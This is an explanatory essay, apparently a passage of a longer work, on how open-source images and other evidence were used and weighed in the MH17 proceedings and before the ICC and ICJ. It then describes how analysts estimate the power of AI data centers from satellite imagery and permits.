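In November 2014 Bellingcat argued that the launcher belonged to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade, based in Kursk. Russian drivers and bystanders had posted videos of a military convoy heading from Kursk toward the Ukrainian border in late June. One launcher in the convoy had a three-digit number with the middle digit worn away. Its markings and the damage to its side skirt matched those on the launcher in the pictures from 17 July. Soldiers' posts linked the convoy to the brigade.

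The strength of such a match depends on how often the same features would agree by chance. Suppose analysts compare six features, and each would match on one launcher in four. If the features are independent, one launcher in 4^6, or 4,096, would match on all six. Among 500 launchers, the expected number of accidental matches is 500 / 4,096, or about 0.12. An irregular tear in a skirt is far rarer than one in four, which makes the match stronger. A brigade tends to paint all its vehicles alike, so painted markings help to identify the unit but not the individual vehicle.

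Even a perfect match would show only that the brigade had the launcher in June. Russia could have supplied it with a Russian crew or handed it to the separatists, and the pictures do not show which.

### What the Joint Investigation Team added

The Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine ran the criminal investigation together as the Joint Investigation Team. In May 2018 the team announced that the launcher came from a Russian army unit, according to the Dutch government's *Russia responsible for downing of Flight MH17*. Bellingcat had already named the same unit. The team compared the launcher with both Ukrainian and Russian Buks, which reduced the risk of noticing only the similarities that fit a theory. But both investigations used many of the same pictures, so their agreement helps confirm the comparison but not the reliability of the pictures themselves.

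Forensic examiners recovered evidence that no outside group could get. Metal fragments from the wreckage and the bodies of crew members included some in the bow-tie shape used in one type of Buk warhead. The Dutch Safety Board, which investigated the cause of the crash separately from the police, also concluded in 2015 that a Buk missile had brought down the plane. It calculated a possible launch area of 320 square kilometers, far too large to identify a particular field.

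Photographs of a smoke trail helped to narrow down the launch site. A photograph taken from a known spot gives a direction but not a distance, so investigators needed another observation along the same line. Satellite data showed apparent traces of a fire in a field near the village of Pervomaiskyi, according to NL Times' *Court* (2022), a report on the eventual verdict.

Intercepted phone calls connected individuals to the launcher. Ukraine's security service had recorded many of the calls, so investigators compared them with phone-mast data, which show roughly where a phone was. But according to the Public Prosecution Service (2021), the separatist Leonid Kharchenko could no longer be heard on intercepted calls after 14:10, more than two hours before the missile hit, and his fellow defendant Oleg Pulatov could not be heard after 13:36. Prosecutors covered part of this gap with historical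 telecom records, which do not include what anyone said. The gap made a witness to the launch much more valuable.

### The trial in The Hague

Dutch prosecutors charged Girkin, Kharchenko, Pulatov and Sergey Dubinskiy. They claimed the four had led a separatist movement and requested an anti-aircraft system to use against Ukrainian military jets. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that the prosecutors' evidence came mostly from intercepted calls and social-media posts, along with forensic work.

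In November 2022 the Hague District Court wrote that it had "no doubt whatsoever" that a Buk missile fired from the field near Pervomaiskyi had hit the aircraft. Its *Summary of the day in court* (2022) cites photographs of the smoke trail, a protected witness, satellite images, intercepted calls, phone mast data, and photographs and videos of the launcher arriving and leaving. The court therefore accepted the public images as evidence, but relied on them in combination with other sources. If one video had turned out to be false, the remaining evidence would still have supported most of the case on the weapon and launch site.

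That summary relies on the images themselves, and the judges did not have to decide whether Bellingcat was trustworthy. By the trial, the Joint Investigation Team had made its own comparison and could explain it in court. Bellingcat had found and sorted material early and had given the team a report on members of the brigade. Those contributions are best described as leads, even though Bellingcat had published the main conclusion more than three years before the team did.

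The protected witness was a separatist fighter who said he had seen the launch. Because his identity is secret, the public cannot investigate his past or motives. Dutch law limits this risk by forbidding convictions based solely or decisively on anonymous statements. His account of the launch location could also be compared with the smoke trail and the mast data, which did not depend on his honesty. Anonymously uploaded videos are less of a problem because investigators can geolocate them.

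### Russia's other accounts

Russian officials and companies have offered several explanations that cannot all be true. In July 2014 the defense ministry said a Ukrainian jet had approached the airliner. It also published satellite images that supposedly showed Ukrainian Buk launchers away from their base. The following year Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk, agreed that a Buk was responsible but calculated a different launch site, which it said Ukraine controlled.

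The judges considered alternative versions of events, and the presiding judge called some of them "fantastical", according to European Pravda's *Dutch Court Confirms Ukrainian Version of MH17 Disaster* (2022). NL Times reports that they doubted the reliability of Almaz-Antey's experts, partly because of the company's ties to the Russian state. They also found it "incomprehensible" that anyone could have fabricated so much evidence so quickly without leaving a trace. This reasoning is a good answer to a general claim of fakery but would be weak against a specific claim that somebody had edited one recording.

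Bellingcat's first analysis of the Russian satellite images was flawed. In 2015 it used software that looks for differences in image compression and announced that the ministry had altered the pictures, but image-forensics specialists objected that the method was too subjective to support this. Bellingcat then obtained a commercial satellite image of the same Ukrainian base from 17 July, and the ground and vehicles in it did not match the Russian picture with that date. This comparison was much more persuasive because skeptics could repeat it.

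In 2018 Russia's defense ministry said that serial numbers on recovered missile parts matched a missile that a Soviet factory had sent to a unit in Ukraine in 1986. Russia still relies on such markings, and on Ukraine's failure to close the airspace above the fighting, in TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*. Even if the 1986 record is genuine, it does not show who held the missile over the next 28 years. The airspace argument has some merit as a criticism of Ukraine, since closing the airspace would have saved the passengers, but it has no bearing on who fired the missile.

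### Why one man was acquitted

The court sentenced Girkin, Dubinskiy and Kharchenko in their absence to life in prison. It also granted 308 compensation claims totalling more than 16 million euros, according to KHPG, a Ukrainian human rights group. The judges held the three men responsible for their roles in obtaining and deploying the weapon, and did not need to know who had fired it to do so.

The judges acquitted Pulatov. He knew about the launcher, but the evidence did not show that he had contributed enough to its use. More footage of the truck would not have shown this, because the videos recorded where the launcher was but not Pulatov's role.

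Pulatov was also the only defendant whose lawyers contested the case. They challenged the evidence on the weapon and the launch site as well as on his own role. The judges' main factual findings are more reliable because they heard these opposing arguments first, even though they acquitted him.

The court also found that Russia had overall control of the separatist forces (van den Berg and Sterling, 2022, *Judges say Russian-made missile brought down flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014*). But because a criminal court tries individuals, it could not order Russia to do anything.

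### The case before the ICAO Council

Australia and the Netherlands had meanwhile brought a case against Russia itself, applying to the ICAO Council on 14 March 2022 under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention. They alleged a breach of Article 3 bis, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. States agreed to add this article in 1984, a year after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner.

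The Council upheld its jurisdiction in 2023. Russia took part in the proceedings until 17 June 2024, when it withdrew, saying it did not recognize that jurisdiction (Meduza's *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines* (2025)). The Council held hearings on the merits without Russia in June and October 2024 and February 2025.

On 12 May 2025 the ICAO Council voted by secret ballot. Tweede Kamer's *Vliegramp MH17* (2025), a letter from the foreign minister to the Dutch lower house, reports 22 votes in favor, 3 against and 10 abstentions. ICAO announced that the claims were "well founded in fact and in law" and that the Council had never before decided the merits of a dispute between states.

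The Council adopted its written reasons on 30 June, seven weeks after the vote. ICAO had not published them by March 2026, but Russia attached them to its later appeal. *Can an aggressor invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* (Pezzano, 2026) quotes the paragraph on armed conflict. Article 89 provides that the convention does not affect states' freedom of action in war. The Council read this together with the ban in Article 3 bis and concluded that military operations do not violate the ban if they comply with international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians in war. On this reading, a state cannot escape the ban merely by showing that a war was going on.

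The Chicago Convention does not set a standard of proof, and the standard the Council applied is now in dispute. According to the American Society of International Law, Russia's appeal challenges the Council's assessment of that standard, its handling of evidence and its attribution of the attack to Russia. The main complaint about the evidence is that the Council deferred to the conclusions of the Joint Investigation Team and the Dutch Safety Board. Foysal (2025), in *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*, points out that the Netherlands, an applicant in the case, helped produce both sets of conclusions.

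Australia and the Netherlands had asked the Council to order negotiations and supervise them so that they kept to a timetable (the Dutch government's *ICAO Council*). On 21 May 2025 the Council decided that the parties should immediately begin good-faith talks on reparation and report back regularly, but it did not set an amount of compensation. The decision was unanimous, so members who had not supported the finding in the secret ballot also accepted its main consequence.

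### The judgment in Strasbourg

On 9 July 2025 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible, in a case that combined the Dutch complaint with several from Ukraine. It found that Russia had violated the right to life by deploying the Buk and failing to take suitable measures to prevent the deaths.

The Strasbourg judges also ruled on Russia's conduct after the crash, which Article 3 bis does not cover. They found that Russia had failed to investigate properly and had not cooperated enough with requests for information from the Netherlands and the Joint Investigation Team. Its denial of any involvement had added to the relatives' suffering, which was severe enough to breach the ban on torture and inhuman treatment. Responding to an investigation with false accounts can therefore be a further violation.

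The European Court normally requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, though it can draw inferences when a state withholds information. Its judgment is final, while the Council's decision is open to appeal. But the two rulings share much of their factual basis. ULAG, a Ukrainian legal group, notes that the European Court relied on evidence from the criminal proceedings, and says the Court's findings follow those of the Joint Investigation Team and the Hague court.

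### How much rests on open sources

| Question | Public images and posts | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Was the weapon a Buk? | Photographs of the smoke trail | Fragments from the wreckage and bodies |
| Where did it fire from? | Photographs of the smoke trail | Protected witness, satellite images, phone-mast data |
| Who brought it there? | Images of the route | Intercepted calls, phone-mast data |
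| Which unit owned it? | Videos of the June convoy, soldiers' posts | The Joint Investigation Team's own comparison |
| Who fired it, and on whose orders? | Nothing conclusive | Too little to bring charges |

Open-source material comes closest to proof on the fourth question. If the June videos were false or showed a different launcher, the link to the Kursk brigade would be in serious doubt. On the first three questions, the public images mostly corroborate evidence that investigators obtained in other ways.

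The Council relied on open sources mainly at second hand. People posted the images, Bellingcat and the Joint Investigation Team analyzed them, and the Council used the team's conclusions. The two judgments and the Council's vote draw largely on the same investigation, so an undetected error in it could have affected all three. The Hague trial reduced this risk more than the later proceedings did, because defense lawyers challenged the evidence there.

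The evidence is weakest on attribution to Russia. Investigators have not publicly identified the launcher's crew. In February 2023 the Joint Investigation Team said there were strong indications that President Putin had approved supplying the launcher. It also said there was too little evidence to prosecute, and it suspended its work. Russia is responsible if its soldiers fired the missile, because an army is part of the state, but if separatists fired it, the applicants have to show a sufficient link between the separatists and Russia.

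The Hague court's finding of "overall control" may not be enough to attribute the separatists' acts to Russia. In its 2007 Bosnian judgment, the ICJ rejected that test for attributing an armed group's acts to a state. It required either the group's complete dependence on the state or the state's effective control of the particular operation. Proof that a Russian brigade owned the launcher helps meet either test, particularly if separatists could not have operated such a complex weapon without Russian help. But ownership alone does not prove that Russia controlled how the launcher was used.

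### A vote by governments

Russia's most serious objection is that the Council members are government representatives, not independent judges. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, told reporters that the Council had rubber-stamped an investigation by countries hostile to Russia, according to TASS.

The voting rules offer only partial protection against conflicts of interest. A party to a dispute cannot vote on it, so Australia, then a Council member, was excluded, leaving 35 of the 36 members eligible. Malaysia could vote, although it belonged to the Joint Investigation Team and its national airline had lost the aircraft. A judge with similar connections to a case would probably have had to withdraw. Malaysia's vote has not been made public, but it could not have changed the outcome, because the finding needed 19 votes and received 22.

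The secret ballot lets a small state vote against a powerful one without fear of retaliation. But it also hides who abstained, so nobody can ask those members whether they doubted the evidence, doubted the Council's jurisdiction, or wanted to stay out of the dispute. The Council adopted its reasons after the vote, so they explain a result that the members had already reached.

Russia's own conduct weakens its objection. It has brought a separate case to the same Council against 37 states over airspace restrictions and aviation sanctions. *Moscow's Diplomatic Moves in Montreal* suggests this case may test whether the Council can approve a decision at all. Respondents on the Council cannot vote, and the remaining members may not be able to produce the 19 votes needed, a problem that grows with the number of Council members involved in a dispute.

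Unlike the Council's makeup, Russia's absence was its own choice, and any accused state could block a ruling if leaving were enough. Still, nobody at the merits hearings challenged the applicants' evidence on Russia's behalf. Pulatov's lawyers had contested the weapon and the launch site in The Hague, but they were defending one man, not the Russian state. The Council's finding that a Buk fired from separatist territory destroyed the aircraft is therefore much better supported than its finding on attribution.

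### The appeal

Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September 2025, five days before the deadline, and filed its full written argument on 29 June 2026. Zakharova said in November 2026 that the appeal had nine grounds, covering law, procedure and facts, and that the Council's decision was suspended during the appeal (ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026)). Article 86 of the convention does suspend this kind of decision while an appeal is pending.

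The freeze also affects the victims' relatives. The European Court postponed its ruling on compensation partly to take account of what happened at ICAO, and the required negotiations there now have to wait for the ICJ.

The appeal partly addresses the complaint that a political body decided the case, since judges can now examine it. Foysal expects them to review both the law and the facts, but argues that they should defer somewhat to the Council's assessment of the evidence. There is a good case for very little deference on attribution, because the Council consisted of diplomats and aviation officials, heard only one side on the merits, and had itself deferred to earlier reports.

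Russia's main argument before the ICJ is that Article 89 excludes armed conflict from the convention, so the Council had no power to decide. Pezzano replies that an aggressor should not be able to invoke the article, but concedes that Russia's legal status as an aggressor in eastern Ukraine was less clear in 2014 than after its 2022 invasion. If the ICJ accepts Russia's argument, it will overturn the Council's decision without assessing the evidence on whether Russia supplied the launcher or who fired it.

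## Admissibility and weight before international courts

Russia's appeal brings the MH17 dispute before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which has almost no rules excluding evidence. The International Criminal Court (ICC) has some, but its judges seldom use them. Both courts distinguish admissibility (whether they will consider an item at all) from weight (how much it counts toward a conclusion). They usually admit relevant material and decide its weight later.

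### Why international courts exclude so little

National courts exclude more evidence than international courts do, especially in common-law countries. In an American trial, a witness generally can't repeat what somebody else told her as proof that it was true. A lawyer who wants to show a video must first offer some evidence that it is genuine. A judge may exclude genuine evidence because the police broke the law to get it. These rules exist partly to stop jurors from giving weak evidence too much credit, and partly to deter police misconduct.

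International courts have professional judges instead of juries, and the judges must give reasons for their decisions. White (2023), in *Closing cases with open-source*, writes that the rules of the international criminal courts are a compromise between common-law and civil-law systems. The drafters of these rules preferred flexibility, as the Nuremberg tribunal had, because the judges would face many questions for the first time.

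The ICJ also has a practical reason to accept some second-hand material, since a state could otherwise defend itself by closing its borders. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the ICJ held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping Albanian waters for mines without permission, but it still used what the British navy found.

ICC judges can rule on admissibility when a party submits an item or leave the question until the end. The disadvantage of waiting is that a party may not learn which items mattered until it reads the judgment. Even then, the judgment may not cover every item; in 2022 one trial chamber said it would consider them all but might not discuss each one. A lawyer's statement that a court "accepted" a video may therefore mean only that the video is in the file. White finds the courts' handling of digital evidence largely opaque, probably because judges are not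 experts in it and depend on expert testimony or other corroboration.

### The ICC's test

Under the ICC's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, judges deciding on admissibility consider three things:

- **Relevance:** whether the item makes a disputed fact more or less probable.
- **Probative value:** how much it can prove, given its source, reliability and authenticity.
- **Prejudice:** whether using it would harm the fairness of the trial or the evaluation of a witness's testimony.

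A video of soldiers shooting prisoners is relevant if the charges cover that shooting. Its probative value depends on its reliability and authenticity, which White distinguishes. Evidence is reliable if it is what it is claimed to be, and authentic if it has not been manipulated. An unedited clip of a 2014 shooting that somebody posted as a 2017 shooting is authentic but not reliable. Metadata, geolocation, origin and chain of custody help in assessing both properties. The video could be prejudicial if the prosecutor submitted it too late for the defense to have it examined.

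In 2007, International Criminal Court judges in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga noted that the Court's rules do not expressly require a complete chain of custody for evidence to be admitted.

A separate rule covers evidence obtained by violating the Rome Statute or internationally recognized human rights. Judges must exclude it only if the violation casts substantial doubt on the evidence's reliability, or if admitting it would seriously damage the integrity of the proceedings. In a case about bribed witnesses, for example, the defense tried to exclude Western Union's records of money transfers. After an Austrian court overturned the orders under which prosecutors had obtained the records, the ICC judges accepted that the collection had violated privacy but kept them in evidence.

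International courts do sometimes exclude publicly available documents. In 2015 the Special Tribunal for Lebanon refused to admit American diplomatic cables that defense lawyers had taken from WikiLeaks, because the lawyers had not shown that the cables were authentic. Publication on WikiLeaks did not prove that American diplomats had written them.

### Execution videos and demolished shrines

In August 2017 the ICC issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a commander in a Libyan armed brigade, over the killing of 33 people in seven incidents. Videos on social media appeared to show him shooting prisoners or ordering others to shoot them. The judges also had witness interviews and internal orders. A second warrant in July 2018 added ten killings outside a mosque in Benghazi. White lists this second warrant among the decisions that relied on expert reports to authenticate digital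 material.

The warrants required only reasonable grounds to believe that Al-Werfalli had committed the crimes. Libya never handed him over, gunmen killed him in 2021, and the ICC ended the case the following year, so no defense lawyer questioned the experts or suggested another reading of the videos. The case is good authority for issuing a warrant on evidence like this, but it offers little guidance on whether the videos would have supported a conviction.

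De Arcos Tejerizo (2023), in *Digital evidence and fair trial rights at the International Criminal Court*, notes that ICC prosecutors used satellite images from the Satellite Sentinel Project, a private monitoring effort, to investigate Sudan's defense minister at the time. The ICC issued a warrant for his arrest in 2012, but nobody had enforced it when she wrote.

Ahmad Al Mahdi stood trial for destroying mausoleums and a mosque door in Timbuktu, Mali, in 2012. Satellite images showed the buildings before and after their destruction but not who had destroyed them, so videos of him at the sites were essential for linking him to the crime. However, Al Mahdi pleaded guilty, and the hearing in August 2016 took three days. The judges still had to check that the facts supported his plea, but the defense had no reason to attack the evidence.

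The trial of Al Hassan, a member of the Islamic police in Timbuktu during the same occupation, was a better test because he contested the charges. In October 2020 the judges ruled on the prosecution's proposed expert witnesses, and White cites the ruling as an example of the Court's reliance on geolocation. In June 2024 they convicted him of crimes including torture and acquitted him on other charges. Such a mixed result is typical of contested cases. A video can show that a man was present at a public flogging but not his part in crimes committed indoors.

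The law on open-source evidence before international courts is not settled. White quotes the Leiden Guidelines, which found no chamber that had discussed the admissibility of social-media evidence or set specific requirements for it.

In June 2013, ICC pre-trial judges declined to send Laurent Gbagbo, the former president of Côte d'Ivoire, to trial on the evidence then before them, and gave the prosecutor more time. They criticized her for relying heavily on press articles and reports by non-governmental organizations (NGOs). If a report rests on anonymous sources, neither the judges nor the defense can assess how trustworthy those sources are. The judges confirmed the charges a year later, but a trial chamber acquitted Gbagbo in 2019.

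### What the ICJ prefers

At the ICJ, the two states supply nearly all the evidence, mostly in writing. In *Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Uganda* (2005), a case about Uganda's invasion of its neighbor, the Court preferred "contemporaneous evidence from persons with direct knowledge". It was cautious about material prepared specially for the case or drawn from a single source. It also gave particular attention to statements against the speaker's own interest, because a Ugandan officer, for example, has little reason to invent an admission that harms Uganda.

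The best evidence met several of these conditions. Uganda had set up its own judicial commission to investigate claims that its forces were plundering Congo, and experienced judges cross-examined people who had been directly involved. The ICJ relied heavily on the commission's findings, many of which embarrassed the Ugandan government.

The Court had no fixed rule for UN and NGO reports, and how a report's writers got their information mattered more than which organization employed them. On one disputed point, the Court set aside several NGO and press reports, along with passages of a UN Secretary-General's report that relied on second-hand accounts. But it used other UN reports, when credible sources corroborated them, to establish that massacres and other abuses had occurred.

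Two years later, in the Bosnian genocide case, the Court named three factors that affect the value of a report: its source, the process that produced it, and its quality. The findings of a criminal trial rank well above an anonymous press report because of the process that produced them. The Court could use such findings for Srebrenica because the Yugoslavia tribunal had already tried some of the perpetrators.

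### The Gambia v. Myanmar

Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026), written before the judgment in the Rohingya case, points out that no international tribunal had made earlier criminal findings about Myanmar that the Court could use. It calls such findings a "stabilising crutch". Without them, the judges would have to rely on witnesses and on what other fact-finders had collected.

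Two UN bodies had collected most of the evidence. The fact-finding mission published reports on what had happened. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which the Human Rights Council set up in 2018, gathers material for later use in court. Myanmar's counsel argued that the mission was not equipped to produce judicial evidence and had not applied the Court's standard of proof, according to pleadings quoted on the annotation site Hypothesis (2026). The mission did not apply that standard, but the interviews and images behind its conclusions may still be good evidence.

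The judges assessed the mission and the Mechanism separately. The Mechanism says that they gave "considerable evidentiary weight" to its witness statements and to six of its analytical reports because of its demanding methods (IIMM's *ICJ*). This is the Mechanism's own account, but it fits the Court's long-standing interest in how evidence was produced. The Mechanism had shared 40 witness statements and nine analytical reports with both sides. These included material that could help Myanmar, such as a report on weapons held by the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, the armed group that Myanmar said it was fighting.

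In January 2026, the Court also heard three witnesses and one expert called by The Gambia, and one witness called by Myanmar. That is few people for a case about more than 700,000 refugees, and the judges received nearly all other accounts in writing.

Social-media posts contributed to the finding on intent. According to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), the Court found that the military had organized a Facebook network that promoted hostility toward the Rohingya. But the judges voted 14 to one to reject the separate charge of direct and public incitement to genocide, as *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* reports. Evidence that the military spread hatred could help explain the purpose of its attacks without proving that it had directly called on private citizens to commit genocide.

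The Court considered that the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths, but it did not settle on a total. This uncertainty did not defeat the case because proving genocide does not require an exact death toll.

The judgment of 19 November 2026 is final, and the case now continues on reparation. Myanmar has two years to report on what it has restored to the Rohingya and what compensation it proposes, and the Court will settle the amount in a later phase. The Court had also ordered Myanmar in 2020 to preserve evidence, and it found that Myanmar breached that order. Such an order is useful early in a dispute because it makes destroying evidence a breach in its own right, even if the original accusation later fails.

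### One anonymous video in two courts

Suppose an anonymous account posts a 50-second video of soldiers burning houses. An NGO geolocates it to a village, and a UN commission repeats the NGO's finding in its report. A prosecutor then submits the video, the NGO's analysis and the UN report to the ICC, and a state attaches all three to its written pleadings at the ICJ.

| | ICC | ICJ |
|---|---|---|
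| Does the court admit the video? | Probably, if an expert or witness can link it to the place and date in the charges | Almost certainly, if the state submits it on time |
| Who can answer questions about it? | The NGO's analyst, if she testifies, but not the unknown uploader | Anyone a party calls to testify; otherwise the other state can reply only in writing |
| Does the UN report add independent support? | Not if the commission only repeated the NGO | Not if the commission only repeated the NGO |

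At the ICC, the defense could ask the analyst which other villages she had considered and whether anyone had told her the location beforehand. The defense would struggle to question the commission's staff, because UN officials have legal immunity for their official work unless the UN waives it. At the ICJ, the accused state could hire its own analyst, and might learn more that way than by questioning the first one.

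Double counting can seriously distort the result. Suppose the verified video raises the odds that the army burned this village from even to 5 to 1. If the judges then multiplied the odds by five for the NGO's analysis and by five again for the UN report, they would reach 125 to 1, a probability of more than 99 percent, without any new evidence. If instead the commission had interviewed refugees who had never seen the video, and their accounts justified multiplying the odds by three, the correct odds would be 15 to 1, or about 94 percent.

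A UN commission's citation of an NGO's video analysis may still add a little weight to it. If the commission checked the NGO's work and rejected many other videos, its acceptance of this one is some evidence that the analysis is sound. But judges can give the citation this weight only if the commission's report describes the checks.

In a large case, it can be hard to see when one source relies on another. The ICJ found that the campaign partly or wholly destroyed about 392 Rohingya villages, the same number that the UN mission had published in 2018 from satellite imagery. The Court's scrutiny makes that count more credible, but citing the Court alongside the mission does not add a second count.

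The Gambia's lawyers described the findings of the NGO Fortify Rights as "consistent and corroborative" across several independent sources, while Myanmar called NGO reports hearsay that deserved little or no weight (Fortify Rights (2026)). Both positions are too broad, because a report can combine new evidence from the group's own interviews with passages from earlier reports, which add none. Courthouse News identifies Matthew Smith, a cofounder of Fortify Rights, as a member of The Gambia's delegation. His role raises a question about the group's independence and is a good reason to check its interviews against sources with no part in the case, though it doesn't make the interviews false.

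### Objections from the defense

De Arcos Tejerizo argues that digital evidence may widen the gap between prosecution and defense because finding, analyzing and assessing it takes so much expertise. If prosecutors disclosed 10,000 videos and each took five minutes to review, one person working 40 hours a week would need about 21 weeks just to watch them, before checking where they were filmed. A legal-aid budget that covers lawyers but not an analyst leaves the defense unable to challenge much of this material.

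One remedy is to fund defense analysts. Another is for judges to appoint an expert who works for neither side, as the ICJ did in 2020 to calculate Congo's losses. A neutral expert costs less than two rival ones, but nobody else in the courtroom may be able to spot her mistakes, so the defense needs enough money to have her work checked.

Missing evidence is a harder problem. ICC prosecutors must look for and disclose material that helps the accused as well as material that incriminates him. NGOs and uploaders have no such duty, and an NGO documenting army abuses may never save a clip of rebels firing from the same village. Sources can also attach conditions to the material they provide. In 2008 the judges halted Lubanga's trial for five months because prosecutors had promised the UN and other sources to keep more than 200 documents confidential and could not disclose them, even though some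 might have helped his defense.

Sorting software could add to the problem. Since 2023 the ICC prosecutor has received submissions through OTPLink, a platform that uses machine learning to review and sort them. If software ranks files by how well they fit the prosecution's theory, staff may never open the ones that contradict it. White describes a rule that would be a sensible model, from the body that succeeded the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals. Prosecutors there must give the defense electronic collections of relevant material and software to search them.

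Defense lawyers also object when analysts become witnesses. A court can test an analyst's explanation of how she matched a roof in a video to a satellite image. But if she also testifies that the video proves an army attack, she is drawing a conclusion that the judges should draw. In 2002 the Yugoslavia tribunal refused to let a prosecution investigator present his summary of witness statements as evidence against Slobodan Milošević, partly for this reason. The safest practice is for analysts to hand over their working files and for someone outside the investigation to repeat the key steps.

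Privacy is the fourth complaint. People who post publicly have not necessarily agreed to let investigators collect years of their posts, and bystanders in a video have not consented at all. Victims' families may not want a court to show footage of a killing. The Western Union ruling shows that a privacy violation alone is unlikely to get evidence excluded at the ICC, so most of the protection has to come from investigators collecting only what they need and from judges ordering faces blurred or closing the courtroom.

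White proposes a permanent international investigative body to replace the temporary ones that the UN has created for Syria, Iraq and Myanmar. It could collect evidence to one standard and give different courts access to the same archive. That would reduce duplication and might help defendants, if the body shared material with both sides as the Mechanism did. But any errors in the archive would affect every court that used it, and governments would have to agree to pay for a body that might investigate them.

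### How people judge video evidence

Free admission assumes that judges can give each item the right weight. Experiments give some reason to doubt this. Volunteers tested by Tan and colleagues misjudged fakes, and viewers can also disagree about video that is undoubtedly genuine.

Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009) showed about 1,350 Americans a video of a police chase filmed from the patrol cars. The US Supreme Court had treated the video as so clear that no reasonable juror could disagree about the danger the driver posed. Most viewers agreed with the Court, but opinions varied with race, income, politics and cultural outlook. People who watch footage of a military operation may likewise differ depending on whether they identify with the soldiers or the villagers.

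The way a video is presented can also affect how it is interpreted. Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016) found that people who watched a real shooting in slow motion were more likely to think that the gunman had meant to kill. Watching it at both speeds reduced the effect but did not remove it. Investigators often slow a clip down to show a face or a weapon, and this could make the act look more deliberate than it was. Judges should see the clip at normal speed first, without arrows or captions.

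These volunteers were members of the public. International judges have more training, discuss the evidence with colleagues from other countries and must publish their reasons. Those safeguards probably help, but a slowed video may still change a judge's view of intent without her noticing, and she can explain only the influences she is aware of.

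## Estimating data-center capacity from satellite images and permits

In a dispute over AI computing power, judges or delegates would have to weigh an estimate that analysts calculate from the equipment around a building, which is harder to check than a video. Satellites cannot count the chips, which are indoors. But chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands beside the building or on its roof.

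Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group uses this machinery to estimate capacity for its public database of AI data centers, launched in November 2025. In an interview for 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Denain, who works on the project, said the group first wants to know a site's power and often has little other information about the site.

### Finding and recognizing a site

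Epoch AI usually first learns about data-center sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts scanned satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched those at an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. The analysts also find sites by accident, as when a search for one of Meta's data centers in Ohio turned up new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

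Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory:

- **Cooling equipment:** rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof.
- **Backup generators:** rows of plain, container-like boxes beside the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks.
- **A substation:** in the United States, usually a gray slab with electrical equipment and cables on it.

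Each feature can be misleading on its own. A substation may serve a neighboring factory, and in China and the United Arab Emirates, substations may be inside buildings. A building the size of a data center is probably a warehouse if it has only trucks and loading areas around it, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research organization.

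Researchers disagree about the smallest data center that analysts can find in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on enforcing AI agreements, puts the limit for reliable detection at about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, which concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, analysts probably could not always pick out even these without already knowing where to look. Most of Epoch AI's discoveries start with a tip, which fits the more cautious view. A government with more images and analysts might do better.

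### Dating construction and reading permits

Data centers open in stages, so analysts need a date for each building. The European satellite Sentinel-2 provides free, frequent images with 10 m pixels, which are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Analysts need commercial images with pixels of 30 cm or less to count cooling fans.

Land clearing began at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, in November 2021. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* treats the first building as operational from April 2024, because its roof had been finished for six months and the surrounding equipment had looked complete for five. No image showed Google installing servers, so the date depends on an assumption about how long that usually takes.

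Forecasts are much weaker. The same page predicts that a fourth building will open in January 2028, which assumes that work on its foundation began at the end of May 2026. An image from mid-May showed only empty, cleared land.

Permits can provide details that satellite images don't show. American data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators. The application may give the number and capacity of the generators, the owner, and the number of buildings planned. Companies often install enough backup power to run the whole site, but this is becoming less common at the largest AI data centers, where the generators' total capacity may be well below what the site uses. Companies also change their plans after filing them. Microsoft, for example, paused construction of the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in January 2025.

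### From cooling units to IT power

To estimate how much heat a cooling unit can remove, Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of products. It found that capacity depends closely on the type of equipment, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. The next step is to convert cooling capacity into IT power, the power available to the computing equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

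The formula includes an overhead because the cooling system also removes heat from lights and power supplies. To get the power of the whole site, analysts multiply again:

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power capacity to its IT power capacity. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

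One building at Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model gives them a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document for the site gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat:

144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

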